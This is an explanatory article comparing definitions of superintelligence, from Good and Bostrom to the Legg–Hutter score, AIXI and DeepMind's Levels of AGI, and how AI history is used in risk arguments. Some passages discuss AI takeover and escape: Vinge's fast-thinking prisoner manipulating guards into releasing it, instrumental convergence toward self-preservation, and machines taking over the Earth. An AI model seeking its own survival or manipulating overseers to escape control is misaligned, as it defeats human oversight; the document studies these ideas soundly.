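# Definitions of superintelligence and the use of AI's history in arguments about risk

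## Superintelligence and the history of AI in outline

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in almost all domains, a definition that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It could in principle be biological, but writers now nearly always mean a machine, or artificial superintelligence (ASI). Research under the name artificial intelligence (AI) began in the mid-1950s, and its founders wanted machines that could imitate every feature of human intelligence. In the seventy years since, the field has produced some spectacular results but has also gone through long periods when funding and confidence were low.

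People who expect superintelligence and people who doubt that it is coming both appeal to the history of AI. The first group points to the progress from toy programs to systems that outdo specialists, and the second to the many confident forecasts that failed. They disagree partly about what happened and partly about what "superintelligence" means.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Chess most easily shows the difference between the main terms. Stockfish, a free chess program that runs on an ordinary phone, beats every human player. In 2014 it played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world. Nakamura had help from another chess program in two of the games and a pawn's advantage in the other two, but Stockfish still won the match. Stockfish is narrow AI, meaning that it performs only one task, which in its case is choosing a move in a given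 chess position. It cannot translate a sentence, plan a journey or learn a card game.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. A single AGI system could write a letter, follow an argument or learn an unfamiliar game about as well as a person can. A superintelligence would far outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks, much as Stockfish does at chess.

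*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, sets these terms out on a grid. The rows give a system's performance compared with people, in six levels from "no AI" to "superhuman", where the system outperforms 100 percent of humans. The columns give generality, which is either narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). The chess program Stockfish is in the top level of the narrow column. The general cell at the same level is labelled "Artificial Superintelligence", so on this scheme a superintelligence differs from Stockfish only in breadth.

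Real systems are hard to place on such a grid. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper, describes it as an early example of superhuman performance. Morris and colleagues put it one level lower, with systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. If researchers at one company can classify a chess computer in two ways, a system with thousands of different abilities will be harder for them to classify.

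A definition of superintelligence depends heavily on the comparison group, the humans with whom the machine is compared. This could be a median person, the best individual or a large organisation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, uses two comparison groups. AGI must perform as well as a median human on most cognitive tasks, while ASI must achieve more than large groups of human experts can on virtually all tasks. The paper excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

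A system can also be far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Today's models already are, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. The phrase "human-level AI" is therefore slightly misleading, because it can suggest a system with the abilities of an average person.

### How people have built AI

In symbolic AI, a programmer writes down facts and rules as explicit symbols, and the program applies logic to them to reach new conclusions. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leading researchers in this tradition, argued that a system with enough structured facts and premises would eventually show broad intelligence.

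A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns from data. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives good answers on examples. Today's leading models, including the chatbots that most people now think of as AI, are based on neural networks.

An expert system is a program that stores specialists' knowledge of a field such as law or medicine as rules, and applies those rules to particular cases. Expert systems are a branch of symbolic AI and were its main commercial form in the 1980s.

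Both symbolic AI and neural networks were part of AI research plans from the beginning. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested that much of human thought might consist of manipulating words according to rules, which is the symbolic idea, and a few lines later asked how a set of artificial neurons could form concepts. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, and that a shortage of computing power mattered less. Most researchers today would give computing power more weight.

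### A timeline from 1955 to 2026

The entries from the 1956 workshop to 2012, except the chess match, follow IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a short magazine account of the standard history. An "AI winter" is a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply. The timeline uses the term where the standard history does, without assessing how well it fits.

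- 1955–56: John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon propose a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The workshop takes place the following summer and lasts about eight weeks.
- 1958: The New York Times reports on the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built with money from the US Navy. It has 400 light sensors and about 1,000 artificial neurons.
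- 1970s: Government funding dries up after a decade of generous support in the United States and Britain. This is the "first AI winter".
- Early 1980s: Expert systems attract investors. In 1984 Douglas Lenat starts Cyc, a project to write down common sense as rules, which reaches 24.5 million rules by 2017.
- Late 1980s: The market for expert systems collapses, and the "second AI winter" begins.
- 1997: Deep Blue defeats Kasparov in a six-game match.
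- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network by the doctoral student Alex Krizhevsky, wins a contest in recognising images with an error rate of 15 percent. The runner-up's rate is 26 percent.
- 2016: AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large neural network trained on text.
- November 2026: Claude, a model from the company Anthropic, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.
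- December 2026: After AI-related advances in code-breaking, the US government and companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft urge a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

The last two entries come from *AI #196* and *AI #197*, published a week apart in the newsletter of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi.

As of December 2026, AI systems solve problems that had defeated the best human specialists for decades. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, the results include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. Genewein and colleagues list this proof along with the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They still judge current models not general enough to be AGI. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's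 newest flagship, is a good example of uneven abilities. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wanted.

### From a definition to a conclusion about risk

Arguments that superintelligence should worry people vary a good deal in detail, but most have the same four steps:

1. A definition. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds humans across almost all domains.
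2. A claim about AI's past. Machines have overtaken people at one task after another, and lately single systems have become good at many tasks.
3. An inference about AI's future. If this continues, someone will build a system that meets the definition, perhaps soon.
4. A conclusion about risk. People might be unable to control such a system, and the harm could be enormous, so the danger deserves attention before the system exists.

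Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* is an early example of the first three steps. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far smarter than the most able people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He then estimated the processing power of the human brain, asked when computer hardware would match it, and considered how programmers might get the software, for example by copying the way brains work. From this he argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, by contrast, starts with past developments and present capabilities and gives the definition only on page 22, as the online guide *Superintelligence Reading Group* shows. Readers therefore already have a history in mind when they learn what it is supposed to lead to.

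*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a short history of AI, from victories at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi to language models such as GPT-4, which have basic competence in coding, mathematics and understanding images. It describes this history as a "clear trend" towards general systems of increasing capability. Genewein and colleagues rely more on measurement. They estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, has grown about tenfold a year over the past decade, and they ask what another decade of such growth would make possible.

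The argument from an intelligence explosion depends less on AI's long history. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that its abilities grow ever faster. McCarthy and colleagues already thought in 1955 that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported experts' view that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and may set off a runaway loop.

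People disagree at each of the four steps. They disagree about the definition because they choose different comparison groups. Suppose a machine outperformed every individual human at every cognitive task but could not match a large corporation. It would be a superintelligence on the grid of Morris and colleagues. It would not be one for Genewein and colleagues, who have in mind a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The two groups could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether superintelligence had arrived.

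The history of AI can also be read in more than one way. IEEE Spectrum concluded from the decades after Dartmouth that researchers' hopes had often collapsed, and that the setbacks had hardly deterred them. A list of only the tasks at which machines have overtaken people would make progress over the same years look much smoother. The reading also depends on where the history ends. In 2021 the magazine described neural networks as narrow systems that could not carry their abilities from one task to another. Two years later, Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and its rivals as "emerging" AGI, the lowest level of general AI on their grid.

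People who accept the same history can draw different forecasts from it. Their forecasts depend largely on the reference class, which is the set of past cases they choose as a guide to a new one, and on the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in that set. A sceptic may choose past predictions of human-level AI, such as Minsky's in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Someone more worried may choose past measurements of computing power, which have risen steadily for decades. The two sets support opposite forecasts, and we can't tell from the history alone which is the better guide. Genewein and colleagues think it possible that progress will speed up, that the current approach will reach its limits by about 2030, or that AGI will turn out to be a "normal technology" on the scale of the internet, to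 which societies can adapt without great disruption.

The conclusion about risk needs premises beyond the definition and the history. Knowing that a system is very capable is not enough to predict what it will do. Those who are worried often add the claim, called instrumental convergence, that an agent will tend to seek resources and its own survival whatever its final goal, because these help with almost any goal. A critic can deny this, or accept it and still expect people to keep control. Genewein and colleagues point out that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, since physics and the theory of computation set limits for any machine.

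People can also worry about AI without expecting superintelligence. Morris and colleagues note that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety. Their example is a system that gains strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Such a system could be dangerous even if it were still worse than most people at most things.

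## Superintelligence as far exceeding humans in almost every domain

The best-known definitions of superintelligence compare a machine with people. They differ in which people they use for comparison, how far the machine must exceed them, and how many tasks count.

### Definitions from 1965 to 2025

The statistician I. J. Good gave the earliest definition that people still quote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he called a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person and could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.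 His argument depends on the word "all", because if the definition said "almost all", machine design might be one of the exceptions.

Good wrote in his paper's opening sentence, reproduced by the online library organism.earth, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he made his remark about the last invention conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

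The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's definition, including its condition, but used a looser phrase himself. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote of "greater than human intelligence" without specifying how much greater or at which tasks. It might come from computers, from large networks and their users, from close links between people and computers, or from biological improvements to the brain. Vinge also separated "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than speed. He found the strong kind hard to describe, so he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at enormous speed, would add up to one human insight.

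In 1998, Bostrom set a more demanding standard, requiring a superintelligence to be "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, also compared it with the best human brains and required a vast advantage in every significant cognitive domain.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined superintelligence by how far it exceeds human intelligence. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. A machine could be AI+ without ever leading to AI++. Chalmers considers a case in which one generation of machines improves by 10 percent, the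 next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent and so on. Those gains compound to only about 21 percent, however long the process runs, so the machines would stay more intelligent than people but never come near AI++.

Good's definition has a small flaw, because no machine can far surpass people at noughts and crosses, which a careful person already plays perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* (2016) avoids this by requiring that, in every cognitive domain, a machine be either much better than all humans or as good as possible.

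In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the best-known recent case that superintelligence would kill everyone. The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, describes the machine they fear as smarter than humans at everything. On the book's website, *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* lists AI that is "deeply and generally smarter than any human" as one of several things people might mean by general intelligence. The publisher's summary illustrates the size of the gap by comparing a conflict with such machines to a chess game between the best human players and a modern program.

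| Source | Year | Comparison group | Gap | Range of tasks | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Any person, however clever | Far above | All intellectual activities | Whether people could control it |
| Vinge | 1993 | Humans | Any; "strong" form more than speed | Not given | Machine, network, enhanced human or a mixture |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Best human brains | Much smarter | Practically every field | Physical form; consciousness |
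| Chalmers | 2010 | Most intelligent human | As large as from mouse to human | One overall measure of intelligence | How to measure it; consciousness |
| Bostrom's book | 2014 | "Humans", later the best current minds | Greatly above | Virtually all domains of interest, later "many" | Physical form; consciousness |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Any human | Like a chess program against a champion | Everything | Exact meaning of "intelligence" |

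### From "best human brains" to "humans"

The 2014 book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (p. 22). The 1998 definition used the best human brains as the comparison, while this one uses "humans", which lowers the bar if taken literally. A machine could do every kind of mental work far better than an ordinary professional but slightly worse than the best person in each field. It would fail the 1998 definition in every field, but it would meet the 2014 one if "humans" means typical humans.

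"Humans" could also mean humanity working together, which would be a much higher standard. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use this standard when they describe an intelligence explosion as leading to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". Genewein and colleagues' test, which compares a machine with tens of thousands of coordinated experts, sets a standard between the best individual and all of humanity.

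Bostrom probably did not mean to change the comparison group. On page 52, he requires a superintelligence to do far better than "the best current human minds" in many broad domains. This restores the comparison with the best people, but it also reduces "virtually all" domains to "many". People who quote this passage are therefore using a different definition from those who quote page 22.

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence required wisdom. In 2014 he described wisdom as the ability to get the important things approximately right, and argued that a superintelligence might lack it. His example is a huge, well-coordinated organisation that can run almost any business and invent almost any technology, but neglects a danger to its own existence and collapses. The change matters for the argument about risk because the definition no longer gives people a reason to hope that a superintelligence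 would be wise enough to avoid at least the worst mistakes.

Social skills, which the 1998 definition also required, raise a different problem. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a blog essay, points out that people think much faster than they can communicate, whereas computers can share their results about as fast as they produce them. Human emotional intelligence may be a product of that bottleneck. If so, a machine without the bottleneck might never match that intelligence, and nothing could be superior to humans in every respect. The argument is speculative, but it is a reason to prefer "virtually all" to "all".

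### Why Bostrom leaves out physical form and consciousness

Bostrom's 1998 definition covers a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, whether or not it has experiences. He explained in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, that he left the question of experience open because the book is about what might bring superintelligence into existence and what would happen afterwards, and neither question requires a theory of consciousness. Whether a machine can suffer matters a great deal for how people should treat it, but doesn't affect whether a weapon it designs will work.

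Chalmers reaches the same position by a different argument. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a machine could copy human behaviour perfectly and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument doesn't depend on their being wrong, because he stipulates that intelligence, for his purposes, is a matter of behaviour alone. A machine that produced apparently superintelligent results would transform the world even if it had no mind.

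Yudkowsky and Soares also define intelligence by what it does. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on their book's website, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but each turns some other form of energy into motion.

In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) said he thought that this approach counted machines as superintelligent too easily. Bostrom had thought that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy, would be at least weakly superintelligent if it were extended to hold the contents of the Library of Congress. Wilks replied that Watson won largely because it could press the button faster than its human opponents, and that it understood none of the text it searched. This is a good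 objection to the example but a weaker one to the definition, since a system that could not understand text would presumably do badly in many domains and so would not meet the definition.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A chapter of Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on that chapter, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

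A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but thousands or millions of times faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. It could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon at 10,000 times normal speed, and do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day at a million times normal speed.

If the brain belonged to an ordinary person, Bostrom would still call the fast copy a superintelligence, and Vinge would call it weakly superhuman. Chalmers would not count it as one, because he assumes that extra speed alone adds no intelligence. The label may not matter much for the question of risk. Vinge imagines a prisoner locked in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly. Three years of planning for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the guards. Vinge had little doubt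 that the prisoner would eventually think of "helpful advice" for the guards that also led to escape.

Speed helps less with tasks that depend on other people or on physical movement. Wilks doubted that a superfast teacher or diplomat would be very successful, and pointed out that someone with a superfast mind would still turn the pages of a phone book at the usual rate. Bostrom partly agrees, since he expects a very fast mind to prefer working with digital objects. So a fast copy of an ordinary mind might be far ahead of humans in mathematics and programming, but only modestly ahead in negotiation or laboratory work. It would then be odd to say that it greatly exceeded humans in virtually all domains.

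Some also argue that a much cleverer machine would differ from an ordinary human mind only in speed. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including that machine's. In that sense, the person could solve anything the machine can, only more slowly. But somebody has to write the program first, and the person following its steps might not understand them.

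A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together greatly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general domains. Bostrom illustrates it with MegaEarth, a planet like ours but with a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a scientific genius on the level of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. Groups do best when they can split a problem into parts and check the parts separately, as engineers do when they build a spacecraft.

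The MegaEarth example depends on more people producing proportionally more great work. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* disputed this, saying that there may now be at least a thousand times as many composers as in the days of Mozart and Beethoven, but we do not have a thousand Mozarts. The commenter blamed the way science and the arts are organised, which lets people notice only a limited amount of new work. Another commenter thought that earlier generations had already made the easier discoveries. If the first explanation is right, most of MegaEarth's geniuses would go unnoticed unless its people also organised themselves better. If the second is right, its people would still make discoveries faster than we do, though each would take more effort than the last. The commenters had no data that could settle the matter.

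Large firms do not count as superintelligences under either of Bostrom's definitions, but for different reasons. In 1998 he excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, and because a single human brain outperforms them in many fields. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he was willing to treat a firm as a kind of collective intelligence. Existing firms still don't qualify as superintelligences, because a collective superintelligence must far outperform every cognitive system of the early twenty-first century, including those firms. Bostrom accepts that this baseline is somewhat arbitrary. He thinks humanity today might come close to being superintelligent if the baseline were the Pleistocene, when the world had at most a thousandth of its present population.

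Firms are also slow. In an example from the reading-group notes, someone steals chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can respond at once, but no faster than any other person could. The company used its greater intelligence to hire and train the employee, which may have taken months or years. A future firm staffed by fast machines might not be slow in this way, and it could qualify as a superintelligence under the 2014 definition.

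A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. Bostrom compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. He notes that elephants and whales probably have more computing power in their brains than people do, so the human advantage must come largely from how the brain is built. Elephants lack complex language, and no number of them working together would produce a legal system. A quality superintelligence might have some ability that people lack just as completely.

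Bostrom argues that the differences between these forms matter less in the long run, because any of them could develop the technology to create the others. Wilks found this odd. He said that faster processors had not made AI better by themselves, and that progress had come from better theories and algorithms and from greater computing capacity. But Bostrom's point is that a researcher who worked a million times faster could do the research that leads to better algorithms, not that speed automatically turns into quality. This assumes that minds of ordinary quality can find those algorithms given enough time, which anyone who expects human researchers to build a superintelligence also assumes.

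### The objection that the definition is too vague

Wilks pointed out that Bostrom admits his definition is vague, and did not think Bostrom's examples made it clearer. They included solving protein folding and sending out huge numbers of space probes to find habitable planets. Wilks said that few readers know enough about either field to judge whether these tasks require a superintelligence. Protein structure has also turned out to be a poor test, since AlphaFold, a narrow system, already predicts it better than humans can.

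AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* raises a simpler form of the objection, that if superintelligence only means exceeding human intelligence, then a pocket calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic. Every definition in the table except Vinge's rules this out by requiring breadth or some overall measure of intelligence, and Vinge clearly meant something far more capable than a calculator.

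The vagueness of "greatly" is harder to remove, since the size of a gap depends on the scale. Suppose four successive machines score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on an intelligence test. The gains are equal, but on a logarithmic scale they are about 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, so progress seems to be slowing down. Chalmers admits that his argument for an intelligence explosion can succeed on one scale and fail on another. He suggests using only scales that fit people's ordinary judgments of intelligence, and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. But there is no agreed way to tell when one mind is 100 times as intelligent as another.

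"Domains of interest" leaves even more to the reader's judgment, because Bostrom gives no list that settles which domains count. Suppose a machine outdoes every scientist and programmer but tells bad jokes and often misreads what its users want. Someone who considers humour and tact important domains could say that it is not superintelligent, while a research director might say that it is.

People who are worried about superintelligence usually reply that they do not need an exact threshold. A chess player can know they will lose to Stockfish without knowing how many rating points separate them. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a person caught in a forest fire will burn whether or not they understand the chemistry. Similarly, they argue, machines that took over the surface of the Earth would kill people even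 if nobody had agreed on what intelligence is.

The reply works well for the word "greatly", because if a machine is far enough ahead to be dangerous, it makes no difference whether it is 50 or 100 times as intelligent as a person. It works less well for the range of domains, because the danger depends on which abilities the machine has. People can recognise a fire and know what it does, but they have much less experience of machines that are brilliant at some things and poor at others.

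Chalmers offers a better defence by showing that the argument does not need the word "intelligence". It needs an ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, since better programmers can build still better ones. People must be able to build a machine that surpasses them at this ability. A second ability that people care about for its own sake, such as doing science or making weapons, must increase along with the first. If these conditions hold, and nothing such as a war or a deliberate halt intervenes, both abilities will grow enormously.

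The weak point is the link between designing excellent software and planning a takeover. In people, skill at one kind of thinking tends to go with skill at others. Chalmers warns that machines may not follow the same pattern, and that it is "far from trivial" to show that they do. The uneven abilities of today's models support his warning to some extent. A machine that is good at designing software might or might not be good at planning a takeover, but a definition that requires superiority in almost every domain assumes that it would be.

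A loose definition is also of little use for deciding whether a particular system is superintelligent. Two forecasters who bet on the date of superintelligence need to agree on what would settle the bet. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met, and an official enforcing such a ban would have to decide which systems it covered.

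## Definitions that fix a measure or a threshold

Settling a bet about superintelligence, or enforcing a ban on it, requires a more precise standard than "far exceeds humans". Some researchers have tried to give every possible system a score, so that "more intelligent" means a higher score. Others describe a test that a system must pass to count as superintelligent, such as outperforming a group of experts of a certain size.

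### The Legg–Hutter score

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most general score. It informally defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then defines each part of that phrase mathematically.

An agent can be anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. In each round the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the agent's situation is, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually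 notice and change the guess.

The agent's score combines its results in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
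- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A long string of random digits almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it.

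The limit on total reward removes the need to choose when to stop counting. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to include an arbitrary cutoff. If the total can't exceed 1, each environment already determines how much early and late success are worth.

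The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all have an equal share of a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Since 10 is the right answer on an intelligence test, Legg and Hutter regard using Occam's razor as part of intelligence.

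To see how much depends on this choice, suppose there were only three tasks, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Task | K | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Most complex | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.4875 |

Agent A can do only one of three tasks, while agent B is very good at two and passable at the third. B's unweighted average is 0.7 and A's is 0.33, but A has the higher weighted total.

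The result can also change with the programming language used to measure complexity. If another language made the middle task the simplest, with K = 1, and gave the first task K = 2, A's total would fall to 0.25 and B's would rise to about 0.64. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a change of 10 bits alters a weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can depend on this choice. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language is simple, but they had no complete solution.

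A narrow agent scores well only if its one task is simple. Deep Blue plays chess very well, but chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Deep Blue also gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one. This fits the common view that a chess computer has no general intelligence.

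The score is less useful for the tasks that make people care about superintelligence. Describing the task of curing a disease or running a company would take a very long program, and an environment whose program is 100 bits longer than another's has about a million trillion trillion times less weight. Two machines could therefore have almost the same score even if one were a far better scientist.

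*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. The objection is serious because the weights determine how agents rank. Legg and Hutter can reply that any finite total over infinitely many environments must favour some of them, but that doesn't show that it should favour the simple ones.

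Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. They suggest estimating the score by generating random programs, testing the agent in the environments those programs describe, and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, noting that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

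Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If they defined it as a sequence that passed a particular list of checks, someone could construct an orderly sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the score as a theory of intelligence, but it doesn't help the person settling the bet.

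Legg and Hutter's measure also leaves "super" undefined, because nobody can say which scores are superhuman without knowing what a human would score. They did not know the human score, and suspected that it might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

### AIXI, the top of the scale

Hutter defined a theoretical agent, AIXI, that has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world, and gives simpler environments higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' theorem. It then works out the results of every course of action in every environment that is still possible, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase its later reward.

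AIXI does best on average, but a less intelligent agent can do better in a particular case. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who says yes gets the note, so by the thirteenth note any sensible player has learned to say yes. But the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI would presumably say yes, which was the intelligent answer given what it knew.

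Nobody can build AIXI, because its calculations require Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Even if it were computable, considering every possible future would take far too long. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues describe the existing ones as impractical. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of engines but not how to build a modern one. The theory also can't account for a world that contains AIXI, because AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. Genewein and colleagues point to recent work that extends the theory to deal with this.

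AIXI gives an exact meaning to "as intelligent as possible", but it doesn't set a threshold for superintelligence, because a machine could be far less intelligent than AIXI and still be far more intelligent than humans.

### Levels of AGI

The grid on which Stockfish and superintelligence share a row is called Levels of AGI. Morris and colleagues designed it to keep performance and generality apart. Above "no AI", the performance levels are:

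- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

"Skilled" refers to the task being tested, so a test of English writing would compare the system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 only as Emerging AGI. In their judgment, the chatbots wrote short essays at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics.

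Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI, their highest performance level for general systems, might have abilities that people lack entirely, such as communicating with animals or decoding thoughts from brain signals.

With two axes, people can specify whether a system lacks breadth, as Stockfish does, or depth, as the chatbots of 2023 did. Researchers can also measure a percentile for a single task, given a good test and a sample of people. But percentiles don't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. A machine slightly better than the best person at every task would be in the same cell as one a thousand times better, though only the second would meet Bostrom's definition, which requires a large gap.

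The grid is less exact about breadth. Morris and colleagues do not settle which tasks count or what share of them a system must master. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since people's abilities are uneven too. If the requirement were 90 percent of 1,000 tasks, a system could fail 100 and still qualify. Whether those were 100 kinds of poetry or everything that involved deceiving people would matter a great deal for safety. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected that the grid has only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they proposed five, based on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered.

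Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a scale meant to keep strong abilities from hiding weak ones. It gives a system marks from 0 to 1 on ten abilities, including planning, memory and coordination with others, and combines them with a weighted geometric mean. Because this mean multiplies the marks instead of adding them, a single zero makes the whole result zero. If we combined the three task scores from the earlier illustration this way, with equal weights, agent A would get 0 and agent B about 0.62, which reverses their Legg–Hutter ranking. But each mark stops at 1, which may represent the performance of an expert team, so the index alone cannot show how far a system exceeds that team. Chojecki's account of superintelligence therefore also relies on how fast a system improves itself.

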